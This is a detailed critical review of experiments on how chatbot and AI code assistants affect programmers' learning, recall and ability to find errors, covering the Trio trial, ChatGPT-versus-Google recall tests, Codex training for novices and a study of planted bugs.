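Most accounts of the trial give a different number. Shen and Tamkin write that the gap is 17%, and the headline of *Anthropic Study*, a report on the software news site InfoQ, says that AI assistance reduces skill mastery by 17%. But a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. The averages in Anthropic's post are 50% with AI and 67% without, a difference of 17 percentage points, but the chart in the same post puts the search group at about 65%, which fits the 4.15-point gap better.

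"17% lower" is also misleading for a difference in percentage points. A score of 50% is about 25% lower than a score of 67%, so the same result could appear in a headline as 15%, 17% or 25%. The effect size and p-value don't depend on the choice of percentage and are consistent with the 4.15-point difference.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the search group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The confidence interval runs from almost seven minutes faster with AI to almost three minutes slower, so AI could still save a useful amount of time.

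Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the search group ran out of time on the second. That difference could also be due to chance (p is about 0.11), but because those four were cut off, the average times may understate how much the assistant helped. If each of them had needed another ten minutes, the search group's average would have been about a minute and a half longer.

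Both groups found the quiz about equally hard, but the search group felt they had learned more from the tasks. So participants seem to have had some sense that the assistant reduced their learning, unlike METR's developers, who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. One person in the AI group admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Another wished they had taken the time to understand the assistant's explanations.

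### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin think the search group learned more because its members made more mistakes and had to fix them without an assistant. They watched the screen recordings and counted every error that appeared when participants ran their code. The median participant had three errors in the search group and one in the AI group. Of the twelve people who completed both tasks without errors, only two were in the search group.

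Many errors were typos in names, and fixing those teaches little about Trio. But the search group also ran into more errors caused by misunderstanding the library than the AI group did. One is the warning about a missing "await". Another appears when a programmer calls a function and passes Trio the result instead of the function itself. Fixing either requires working out how Trio starts its tasks, which the quiz also covered.

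The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. We would expect this if people learn by fixing errors, since the AI group also read plenty of code but repaired less of it. The evidence is weak, though, because Shen and Tamkin did not preregister this comparison, had only a few questions of each type, and do not report a statistical test of whether the gaps differ in size.

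*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a detailed critique on a programmer's blog, questions the explanation that people learn more when they spend more time and encounter more errors. Four people in the AI group repeatedly used the assistant to find or check for errors. They took the longest in that group and scored the lowest, although by that explanation the extra time and errors should have taught them more.

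This suggests that encountering errors isn't enough, and Shen and Tamkin's explanation also requires people to solve them. Seven others in the AI group asked the assistant only conceptual questions, ran into many errors and fixed them without its help. They scored 65% on average, about the same as the search group. Both cases fit the explanation if people learn by fixing errors.

A simpler possible explanation is that people with an assistant read the instructions less carefully because they don't expect to write the code themselves. They would then learn less even if nobody learned anything from errors. To test the two explanations separately, researchers could have everyone read the same introduction, then give some participants code that already contains errors and have them fix it with or without the assistant.

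### Six ways of using the assistant

Individual results in the AI group varied widely around the average. Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort 24 of the group's 26 members into six patterns, based on what each person asked, how often they asked and how much time they spent writing code.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
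| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
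| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the three lower-scoring patterns averaged 33%, compared with 69% for the 12 in the higher-scoring ones. These averages seem to suggest that people should ask for explanations and keep thinking. Shen and Tamkin write in the paper's abstract that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes", as if the pattern were the cause.

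Anthropic's post is more careful and says that the analysis does not draw a causal link. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned which participants got the assistant, but those participants chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and learning, makes the same objection and notes that stronger or more motivated learners may be the ones who ask for explanations. Such learners might have scored just as well if they had asked the assistant to write everything.

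Poor understanding could even cause reliance on the assistant, rather than result from it. Someone who asks good questions during the first task but still doesn't understand nurseries may give up and hand the second task to the assistant. They would then be classed as showing progressive reliance and score badly. The critique *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* treats the 30-point gap between this group and the one that only asked conceptual questions as an enormous effect of a tiny change in behaviour, though it accepts that the causal direction is unclear. The gap might mostly reflect the difference between people who were coping and people who weren't.

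The groups are also very small. With scores as spread out as they were in this trial, the average of two people has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the 86% could easily have been 70%. The gap between those two people and the three who asked for code and explanation together is smaller than the gap's standard error, so there is no good reason to think that asking for the explanation in a separate prompt is better.

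Some groups would score higher than others by chance even if the patterns had nothing to do with learning. If we divided 24 people at random into six groups of four, the best three groups would outscore the worst three by about 15 percentage points on average. The actual gap is 37 points, so the patterns probably have some connection with the scores.

The patterns separated high scorers from low scorers about as well as the scores themselves could, which looks almost too good. If we ranked the same 24 people by quiz score and cut the list in half, we would expect a gap of roughly 33 points between the halves. Shen and Tamkin do not say whether they knew each person's score when they defined the patterns. If they did, they might have unintentionally drawn the lines between similar patterns in ways that fit the scores.

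The evidence about debugging requests is even weaker. People who devoted a larger share of their questions to debugging tended to score lower (p = 0.043) and take longer (p = 0.033). But participants asked only nine debugging questions, compared with 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are stuck are more likely to ask for help with errors.

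Researchers can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the assistant. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. Those whose version gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. The trial is stronger evidence that the kind of help matters than the six patterns are, although it is about school mathematics.

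### What a few syntax hints changed

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots before the main trial. In the first two, many people in the group without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched to another recruitment platform. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two. With five tasks, the AI group would have finished more and met more of the concepts in the quiz, making it hard to compare what the groups learned from the same work.

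In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was much faster than the search group (d = 1.11, p = 0.03) but scored much lower on the quiz (d = 1.7, p = 0.003). Ninety per cent of the AI group finished within the 35 minutes, compared with 60% of the search group.

In the recordings, Shen and Tamkin saw people in the search group struggling with ordinary Python. Some had forgotten how to insert values into text, and others how to write code that catches an error. Neither skill is specific to Trio, so they added hints on both to the instructions for the main trial. The time difference then shrank to about two minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

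An assistant can save time on anything people would otherwise have to look up, including things the researchers don't want to study. Suppose it saves six minutes on Python that people have half forgotten and one minute on Trio itself. Without hints, the AI group finishes seven minutes sooner. If both groups get hints that cover the forgotten Python, the AI group finishes only one minute sooner. The hints make sense for studying how people learn Trio, but nobody supplies them at work, so the main trial may understate the time an assistant would save there.

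It is less certain that the hints caused the change. The quiz effect also fell by more than half between the pilot and the main trial, and hints about Python syntax are a less obvious reason for that. The pilot had only ten people per group, so a difference had to be almost a full standard deviation to be significant, and any significant result was likely to be an overestimate. Shen and Tamkin expected this for the quiz and planned the main trial around an effect of 0.85, half of what they had seen. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the drop in each effect, time and quiz, so chance could explain both.

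*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* uses the pilot to argue that the comparison is invalid. It says the chatbot gave the kind of syntax help that a modern editor provides automatically, while the search group had to work without that help and under more stress, so the trial compared having tools with having none.

That is an overstatement, because the search group had the hints and could look up syntax on the web. The objection also applies more to completion time than to the quiz, which was about Trio and didn't involve writing code. Still, spending five minutes on a formatting problem leaves less time to think about nurseries. If this happened often, the search group was at a disadvantage on the quiz too, but it still scored higher.

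### Told to hurry, for a flat fee

According to Anthropic, participants knew that a quiz would follow. But they were told to finish quickly, and they received $150 regardless of their score. Shen and Tamkin accept that people would have more incentive to learn a library they needed for their job.

Both groups had the same instructions and pay, but these may have made the effect larger. Someone in a hurry can finish with an assistant without learning the library, but with only a search engine they have to understand at least enough to make the code work. If everyone had wanted to learn Trio, more of the AI group might have used the assistant to learn it. One person in that group wrote that they had wanted to understand the library much better but knew there wouldn't be time.

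An experiment with the opposite result supports this idea. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. The researchers told them their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Students who could use AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

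The students in that experiment were reading about gene editing rather than programming, so the instructions are only one possible reason for the difference. An assistant can take over writing code more easily than it can take over reading. But the advantage of students who had AI write the essay for them had faded by the second session, while those who used it as a tutor kept theirs. The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's six patterns.

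Several critics also object that a quiz given minutes after the task measures immediate recall, not skill. *Opinionated Read* asks how participants would have done after a day or a week, or on a later related task. Anthropic agrees that the trial doesn't show whether the quiz predicts long-term skill. Both groups might have forgotten most of what they learned after a month, though *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students who had used AI remembered less both immediately and on a later test.

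*Opinionated Read* also suggests that programmers with one to three years of experience became much faster with AI without learning less. The trial included only four such programmers, two in each group, so the lack of a significant difference between the groups is very weak evidence that they learned equally well. The search group had the higher average at every level of experience.

The post's claims about replication are better supported. Shen and Tamkin did not name the platform or publish the full quiz in the paper, and they say only that the assistant's standing instructions told it to be an intelligent coding assistant. Telling it to explain every answer, for example, might have changed the scores. They did publish the notes from the screen recordings, so others can re-examine the patterns.

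### An older model, used by hand

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less when they hand over the work, but disputes the finding about speed. In the AI group, nine people retyped the assistant's code by hand, nine pasted it, four did both and four mostly wrote their own. The nine who pasted finished fastest, while those who retyped took about as long as the search group. Goedecke calculates that AI users were about 25% faster when the retypers are excluded.

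The fact that some participants retyped the assistant's code is a fair reason to doubt that the result applies to people who work with agents, which edit the files directly. But leaving the retypers out doesn't give a fair estimate of the time saved, because it removes slow people from the assistant group and keeps them in the search group. Some of the retypers may have been slow for other reasons. Using the assistant also took time apart from retyping, since some participants spent up to 11 minutes interacting with it, and a single question could take six minutes to write.

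People who retyped the code scored about the same as those who pasted it, so retyping did not help them learn, either. If effort protects learning, it seems to be the effort of thinking about the code.

Goedecke also argues that a programmer who learns less from each task could still learn more overall by doing more tasks. In this trial, the assistant did not save enough time for that. If the average scores of 50% and 67% are taken at face value, the AI group learned about three quarters as much as the other group. To learn at the same rate, it would have had to finish in about three quarters of the other group's time, or 19 minutes, but it took 23. Even the four people who delegated everything needed 19.5 minutes, and they scored only 39%. With an agent that finishes the task in two minutes, programmers could learn more overall, but only if they learn something from each task they hand over.

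Like other critics, Goedecke wonders why researchers at Anthropic used GPT-4o when better models were available. The choice probably mattered little for these tasks, because GPT-4o could solve both completely. A better model might have spared some people a long series of corrections, which would have made the AI group faster but left them with fewer errors to learn from.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because agents require even less input from the user. Balepur and colleagues found low comprehension scores among students who used an agent, which supports this prediction, although the chatbot in their comparison was far more restricted than the one in the Trio trial.

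Their experiment also partly answers the complaint that a quiz doesn't measure skill. After the questions, students had 20 minutes to add three features to their program, including a reset button and a new way to win, with only the limited chatbot to help. Students who had used the agent started from more complete programs but did only slightly better on the new features. Students with better quiz scores tended to do better on them. So this kind of quiz seems to reflect something people need when they change their code, at least a few minutes later.

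Nobody seems to have repeated the Trio trial, and the wider evidence on programming is mixed. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* combined ten studies with 1,069 learners, published from 2023 to 2025. On average, learners with AI did slightly better in exams, but the difference was not statistically significant (effect size 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). Three of the ten studies let the AI group keep using it during the exam, so those exams did not measure what that group knew without it.

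On the same scale, the result for Trio is about −0.74. This is well outside that confidence interval, but the interval is for the average effect across studies, and results vary widely between studies. Given the reported variation, the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to 1.2. Most of the ten studies were of students on courses that lasted weeks, with teachers and exams that counted, while the Trio participants had 35 minutes and no reason to remember the library afterwards.

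## What students remember after using ChatGPT or Google

The quiz in the Trio trial came straight after the task, so it could not show whether the gap between the groups would last. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and colleagues tested students at the end of the session and again 48 hours later. Students who had used ChatGPT produced better code than those who had used Google, but remembered less about it on both tests. Two other studies of beginners found no clear loss of learning, but neither clearly compared AI with web search.

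### Half a screen for ChatGPT or Google

The 59 participants were computer science students at one university who were taking their first programming course or had recently finished it. The researchers assigned them to the two groups at random but kept the proportion of women similar in both.

Everyone worked at the same kind of workstation, with the screen split in two. The left half showed the tasks and a code editor, and the right half showed either ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, or Google. For the Google group, the researchers turned off Google's AI features and blocked the main AI sites. The ChatGPT group could not search the web, so the results apply to using AI instead of search, not to using both.

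Students had 30 minutes for three C programming tasks, each harder than the last. Each task was a short program with one unfinished function and instructions explaining what the function should do. Students could paste all of this into ChatGPT or Google. Automated tests checked whether each function worked, including on unusual inputs, and gave it up to 5 points.

Afterwards, the students answered ten open questions about the tasks without seeing their code. This tested cued recall, where a question prompts the memory but offers no answers to choose from. The first question asked for a line of the student's own code. The others covered both general programming concepts and details of the student's solution, such as how it handled a particular input. Bergh and colleagues describe these questions but do not print them.

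Three markers, who did not know which tool a student had used, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement). All the students answered the same ten questions again in an online survey 48 hours later.

### Better code, poorer recall

The table shows the main results for the 55 students in the analysis, 29 who used ChatGPT and 26 who used Google. The t-value is the size of the difference divided by its standard error. Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for small samples.

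| Outcome | ChatGPT | Google | t | p | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% | 4.57 | < 0.001 | 1.24 |
| Recall at the end of the session | 41% | 53% | 2.68 | 0.010 | 0.71 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 2.91 | 0.005 | 0.77 |
| Share of the code felt to be one's own | 45% | 81% | 4.03 | < 0.001 | 1.05 |

All four differences remain significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, but the size of the recall gap is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 20 percentage points at the end of the session and from 4 to 23 two days later.

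The researchers left out four of the original 59 students. One was in the ChatGPT group but never used ChatGPT. The other three never started the third task. Two of them had treated Google like a chatbot, which gave them few useful results. The third had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give hints instead of solutions, but the conversation became repetitive and the student ran out of time during the second task.

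Leaving out these four students could bias the comparison, as with the unfinished tasks in the Copilot trial, but they are too few to explain the recall gap. If the two excluded Google students had scored 20% and the two excluded ChatGPT students 80%, the gap at the end of the session would still have been about 7 points.

### A gap that did not grow

The gap in recall between the groups barely changed over the 48 hours, and the change in recall over time did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.391). If ChatGPT had made students' memories fade sooner, the gap should have widened. ChatGPT therefore seems to have reduced how much students took in during the session, rather than how long they remembered it.

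The answers to the question about a line of code show the same pattern. At the end of the session, 22 of the 26 Google students accurately recalled a line, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT students. One Google student and seven ChatGPT students could not recall any. Two days later, 17 Google students and 13 ChatGPT students still recalled a line accurately, while one Google student and 12 ChatGPT students recalled nothing. Going by these counts, the average score on this question fell by about 0.2 points out of 2 in both groups.

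Memory researchers have often found that people who learn more at first don't forget more slowly. According to *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting* (2024), people in an earlier series of experiments forgot word lists and sentences at similar rates over one to five days, however many times they had studied them. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues reached the same conclusion using more repetitions in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* (2022).

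*Measuring forgetting* (2014), a critical review, describes some dispute about how to compare rates of forgetting between groups that start at different levels. If one person learns 60 facts, another learns 40, and each forgets half, the gap between them shrinks from 20 facts to 10, even though both lost the same share. The choice between comparing gaps and comparing shares matters little here, because the Google group kept about 98% of its initial score and the ChatGPT group about 95%.

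Both groups forgot so little, though, that the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in how fast they forgot. Having already answered the questions once may have helped both groups answer them again. Students also knew a follow-up was coming and answered it online, so some might have looked things up.

The result partly addresses the criticism that the Trio quiz measured only immediate recall, because the gap in this experiment was almost the same on an immediate test as on a delayed one. But the delay was only two days, and a programmer might return to a piece of code after weeks or months.

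### Remembering the code or understanding it

People tend to remember material better when they have produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. A student who typed a line of code is therefore likely to remember it better than one who pasted it, even if both understood it equally well. So a student's failure to recall a line is weak evidence that they didn't understand the program.

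Recall is also rarely used to test understanding of code. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) counted 37 studies that asked comprehension questions and only seven that asked people to recall code. In their own experiment, they kept the code visible so that differences in memory would not affect the answers.

The line question explains only part of the gap. Without it, the Google group would have averaged about 49% at the end of the session and the ChatGPT group about 39%. But some of the other nine questions also asked about details of the student's own solution, so they may have the same problem.

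Bergh and colleagues report only the total score and the result for the line question. Separate scores for general concepts and for details would have helped interpret the results. If the ChatGPT students had done worse only on the details, the simplest explanation would be that they hadn't typed the code. If they had done worse on the concepts too, they probably learned less about programming.

Comparing students who used ChatGPT in different ways would also have been useful. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. If recall depended on typing the code, those 14 should have remembered about as much as the Google group, but the researchers do not report their recall separately. The comparison would still be uncertain because students chose how to use ChatGPT,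 as participants did with the assistant in the Trio trial.

Remembering the details of a solution can still be useful, even though a programmer can open the file to find a forgotten line. Someone who remembers how the program handles an empty input, for example, will have a better idea of where to look when it fails. The recall test probably measures something useful, but we can't infer from a lower score how much worse a student would be at changing or repairing the code.

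### Less time with the code

The ChatGPT group spent an average of 16.4 minutes on the three tasks, compared with 24.1 minutes for the Google group. Both groups took about four minutes on the first task, but on the third the ChatGPT group averaged 5.9 minutes and the Google group 11.4. Three ChatGPT students finished the third task in under a minute.

This difference in time alone could explain the lower recall. The ChatGPT group spent 68% as much time on the tasks and scored 77% as much on the first recall test, so it did not remember less per minute. This comparison is rough because students could answer some of the questions from what they already knew.

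Bergh and colleagues chose not to adjust the recall scores for time, because ChatGPT was the reason students finished sooner. This makes sense if we want to know what happens when students get ChatGPT and stop once the work is done. But it leaves open whether students would remember less if they spent as long on the code with ChatGPT as with Google.

In the essay experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI scored higher on the test than those without it, although both groups spent about 33 minutes learning. Students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. But in the Trio trial, programmers with a chatbot scored lower than those without one, even though they spent nearly as long on the tasks. So an assistant can probably reduce what programmers learn in ways other than shortening the time they spend on the code.

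### Effort, pupils and heartbeats

After each task, students rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale. Both groups averaged about 2.9 on the first task. On the second and third tasks, the average rose to about 5.2 in the Google group and about 4 in the ChatGPT group. This difference in how effort changed across tasks is statistically significant, but only barely after correction for multiple tests (χ² = 8.88, p = 0.012, corrected p = 0.047). The effect is medium-sized (partial η² = 0.08) and accounts for about 8% of the variation in ratings that the other factors leave unexplained.

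Both groups also rated the later tasks as more difficult, and here the increases did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.296). Bergh and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT students noticed the tasks getting harder but remained disengaged, which would fit their lower recall. But the ratings would be the same if ChatGPT had only saved students effort that teaches little, such as hunting for a missing bracket.

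The researchers also tried to measure effort physically. An eye tracker recorded pupil size, since pupils tend to widen when people concentrate, and a sensor on the upper arm recorded heartbeats. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups, but much of the data was unusable. The pupil analysis included 118 of 165 possible task recordings, and the heartbeat analysis included only 53, from 24 students.

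The eye tracker may have been less accurate when students wore glasses, leaned towards the screen or looked down at the keyboard. Typing or a loose strap may have disturbed the arm sensor. The baseline was also demanding, as students spent it copying out code, which about half of them rated as at least as much effort as the first task. These measurements are therefore weak evidence that effort was the same in both groups.

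### Whose code is it?

Students with ChatGPT felt that less than half of the code was their own. They agreed less with statements such as "This is MY code", averaging 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3 in the Google group (g = 1.11). Thirteen of the 26 Google students said they would credit themselves as sole developer if they published the code, compared with two of the 29 ChatGPT students. Eleven of the 29 said they would list ChatGPT as an equal or primary developer.

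Much of this may be accurate, since a student who pasted in a complete solution should not claim to have written it. The ChatGPT students' answers averaged 45% but varied widely. Their standard deviation was 39 points, compared with about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100. Many students must have answered near 0 or 100, as we might expect if about half pasted their code and half wrote it.

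In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 students who had worked in pairs for a week to build whole applications with AI agents. In the 14 pairs that could be compared, the students who had submitted more changes to the project than their partners felt more ownership of the code (p = 0.046), but did not report knowing it significantly better (p = 0.37).

People may also be poor judges of how much they contributed. Eleven of the 33 students surveyed had never marked any of their changes as written or edited by hand, yet they credited themselves with a median of 20% of the code. Across all 33, the median student claimed 50% of the ideas and 20% of the code, and 58% disagreed that they could explain any given part of the code to a colleague.

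Students who had read more of the generated code tended to report more ownership and more knowledge, though this may be because stronger programmers read more. Pinto and colleagues had no comparison group without agents, and the assignment required at least 100,000 lines of code, more than anyone could reasonably read in a week.

### Three weeks of Python with and without Codex

An earlier experiment found no loss of learning even though many participants copied the AI's code. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught basic Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. The researchers paired learners with similar scores on a test of basic programming concepts, then randomly gave one of each pair access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for generating code.

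The group without AI had Python documentation for beginners, built into the learning website. Instructors answered questions by pointing learners to the right part of the documentation, and they gave feedback on wrong solutions. The Codex group had all of this too. Kazemitabaar and colleagues do not mention web search, so the experiment compares AI with a small, well-chosen set of teaching materials. These may be much easier for a beginner to use than Google.

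| Outcome | With Codex | Without Codex | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code during training | 80.1% | 44.4% | < 0.001 |
| Writing code a day later, without AI | 61.3% | 62.9% | 0.838 |
| Writing code a week later, without AI | 59.1% | 49.8% | 0.262 |
| Changing code a week later, without AI | 47.5% | 34.8% | 0.092 |
| Multiple-choice questions a week later | 44.1% | 34.6% | 0.129 |

The Codex group did better on all three tests a week later, but chance could explain each difference. For writing code, the confidence interval runs from about 7 points worse with Codex to 26 points better, which is fairly good evidence against a large loss.

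The analysis may favour learners without Codex in one way and the Codex group in another. Kazemitabaar and colleagues excluded test questions on any topic of which a learner had covered less than half. Only nine of the 36 learners without Codex completed the last and hardest topic, compared with 23 of the 33 with it, so their scores probably depend more on easy topics. Learners without Codex also skipped 33% of the code-writing tasks a week later, compared with 14% in the Codex group. Some may have lost interest rather than forgotten how to program, since the Codex group was more eager to continue learning after the course.

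The result probably differs from that of Bergh and colleagues mainly because of the training. After each of the 45 tasks in which learners wrote a program, they had to modify a working version of it without Codex. Learners submitted Codex's output unchanged in about half of the tasks where they used it, but they then had to understand it well enough to modify it. The ChatGPT students in the later experiment could paste in a solution without having to modify it afterwards.

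Kazemitabaar and colleagues also used a different kind of test, asking learners to solve new problems with the same concepts rather than recall their old solutions. Copying code might therefore have harmed recall without affecting scores on this test. The learners also had seven 90-minute training sessions, so those who saved time with Codex could spend that time on more practice.

Stronger beginners seemed to benefit most from Codex. Among learners who had scored well before the training, the Codex group averaged 86% for writing code a week later and the others averaged 63%. Among those who had scored poorly, the Codex group averaged 34% and the others 36%. A rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference between these two effects. This is suggestive, but the researchers compared many outcomes in groups of only 16 to 18 learners.

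### A classroom study with an unclear comparison

Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, studied 27 students in a first course on C. One class section used ChatGPT for an assignment on functions but not for another on structures, which group related data. The other section did the reverse. Andleeb and colleagues do not say whether students working without ChatGPT could search the web, use their notes or ask for help, so we can't tell what ChatGPT was being compared with.

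Students finished faster with ChatGPT, taking 8 minutes instead of 40 on the functions assignment and 14 instead of 32 on the structures assignment. After each assignment, they answered five questions about the concepts. Scores did not differ significantly for functions (p = 0.32) but were higher with ChatGPT for structures (p = 0.046). Students took no later test, so the study provides no evidence about retention.

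The study is counterbalanced, but the benefit is limited because students chose their own sections and the researchers analysed each assignment separately instead of comparing each student's results under the two conditions. Each result is therefore a comparison between two small classes that may have differed from the start. Before the functions assignment, 92% of the students about to use ChatGPT correctly understood the concept, compared with 20% of the others. On the later quiz, twelve students in the ChatGPT group and none in the other correctly answered a question about the uses of functions, but the ChatGPT group may already have known the answer.

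Some of Andleeb and colleagues' results also contradict each other. They state in the abstract that understanding of functions was lower with ChatGPT, but the ChatGPT group gave 40 correct answers and the other group gave 34. They also report better code with ChatGPT for both assignments, but in their table of average scores for structures, the group without ChatGPT scored higher in four of five categories.

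The quiz was too short to show much about students' understanding. One of the five questions on structures asked what a short loop with a misplaced semicolon would print, and nobody in either group answered it correctly.

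## Finding errors in code written by hand or with a chatbot

Programmers often have to find errors in code they produced earlier, which is easier if they understand it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well 35 people could find errors in code they had written with and without a chatbot. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of writing. Participants then took half a minute longer to search the code written with the chatbot, and found fewer errors in it.

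### Two methods to write and one to read about

The participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each task was to write one method, a named block of code that does a single job. One method removed the final line break from a text, another turned percentages into grades, and the third calculated an invoice from the customer type and order size.

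Each participant wrote one method with the chatbot and one without it. For the remaining task, they read only the description and saw no code until later. The researchers counterbalanced the tasks and conditions.

Participants could use search engines, forums and any other online resource, but no LLM apart from the chatbot. The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for the researchers to host themselves, with its slower reasoning mode turned off. The model could solve all three tasks if it had enough context, but it failed all ten times when the researchers gave it only the description of the grades task, so pasting in the instructions was not always enough.

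Participants read each description before finding out whether they would have the chatbot, so less careful reading, which might explain the Trio result, is unlikely to explain a difference in this experiment. The last task may be an exception, because participants could work out which condition was left.

When a participant thought a method was finished, the researchers ran tests on it. If it failed, they showed the participant an example of a wrong result and asked for a correction. Without this check, some methods would have contained accidental errors as well as planted ones, and a participant might have missed planted errors because they had never got the method working. The check also means that the writing times are for code that passed the tests.

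The researchers didn't tell participants about the search for errors until the writing was over, because participants who expected it might have studied their code more than usual. They told participants the study was about code quality and efficiency. They cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on an aid instead of their memory did worse on a surprise memory test, but hardly any worse if they knew the test was coming.

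This secrecy is realistic for code that a programmer expects to use only once. Programmers who know they will have to maintain a method have more reason to read it properly, so the experiment may overstate how much understanding they would lose.

### Planting the errors

A researcher changed each method by hand so that it still compiled but gave wrong results. One kind of change was an off-by-one error, where a number is one too high or too low. Suppose the method for removing line breaks receives the word "Hello" followed by a line break, which is six characters in total. This code keeps all but the last character:

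`text.substring(0, text.length() - 1)`

The result is "Hello". If the researcher changes the 1 to a 2, the code keeps only four characters and the result is "Hell". Other changes included replacing a plus with a minus, reversing a condition, and changing an "else if" to an "if" so that the program could run a step it should have skipped.

Each of a participant's own methods contained four errors. The unseen method contained five, so that participants could not stop once they had found the number they expected. Participants had the task description and an example next to the code, but could not use other resources.

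Oertel and colleagues chose this test because it works the same way for any code and is easy to mark. It has been fairly rare in research on code comprehension. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 experiments published from 1979 to 2019. Participants had to find a bug in seven of them and answer questions about the code in 33. Only one required code the participants had written themselves.

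Finding an error does not always require much understanding. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) notes that programmers can find technical errors, such as syntax errors, by skimming the code. Oertel and colleagues planted no syntax errors, but participants could still recognise a change by remembering the original line.

### More errors found in hand-written code

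| Outcome | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | |
| Share of errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Number of errors found | 124 of 140 | 112 of 140 | 117 of 175 |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

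The time per error is the search time divided by the number of errors found, or the whole search time if a participant found none. The modelled figures come from a regression that adjusts for the task, the order and the participant's experience. It uses logarithms, so a few very slow searches affect it less than they affect the simple averages, which were 37, 60 and 109 seconds.

In the statistical model, participants took 28% longer per error in code written with the chatbot than in code written by hand (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 62% longer, so the slowdown could be trivial or substantial. The researchers did not separately test the difference in the number of errors found.

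The time saved in writing is much more certain. In a similar regression, writing without the chatbot took 91% longer, with a confidence interval from about 51% to 144%.

Participants understood the chatbot's code much better than code they had never seen, taking less than half as long to find each error. Writing prompts, reading the replies and getting the method to pass the tests evidently taught them something about the code. The share of errors found exaggerates this advantage a little, because the unseen method had five errors instead of four. Participants found slightly more errors in total in the unseen code than in the chatbot's, but needed over a minute and a half longer.

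Participants took about 2.7 times as long per error in unseen code (87.2 seconds) as in self-written code (32.5 seconds), which is 168% longer. In one sentence, Oertel and colleagues reverse this comparison and write that participants took "268% longer" per error in self-written code.

Differences between people mattered at least as much as the chatbot. Each extra point of self-rated programming skill, on a five-point scale, was associated with 37% less time per error.

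### Remembering a line or understanding it

After participants had searched for errors, the researchers asked them whether they had found each one because they remembered the original code. Participants said yes for 59.3% of the errors they found in hand-written code and 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot's code.

Memory seems to account for most of the difference in errors found, because participants did almost equally well with both kinds of code once the errors they remembered are excluded. In the hand-written code, they recognised roughly 74 of the 140 errors from memory and found about 50 of the other 66 (76%). In the chatbot's code, they recognised about 38 from memory and found 74 of the other 102 (72%).

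This calculation is rough because people can't always tell whether they remembered a line or worked it out, and the errors they remembered may have been the easiest ones. But it suggests that the experiment's headline figures are weaker evidence about how well people could reason about the code than they seem.

But the test seems to measure more than memory. Participants who rated their understanding of a method one point higher took about 20% less time per error (p = 0.041). Five also said that making mistakes while writing had shown them where to look later, which fits Shen and Tamkin's idea that people learn from fixing their own errors.

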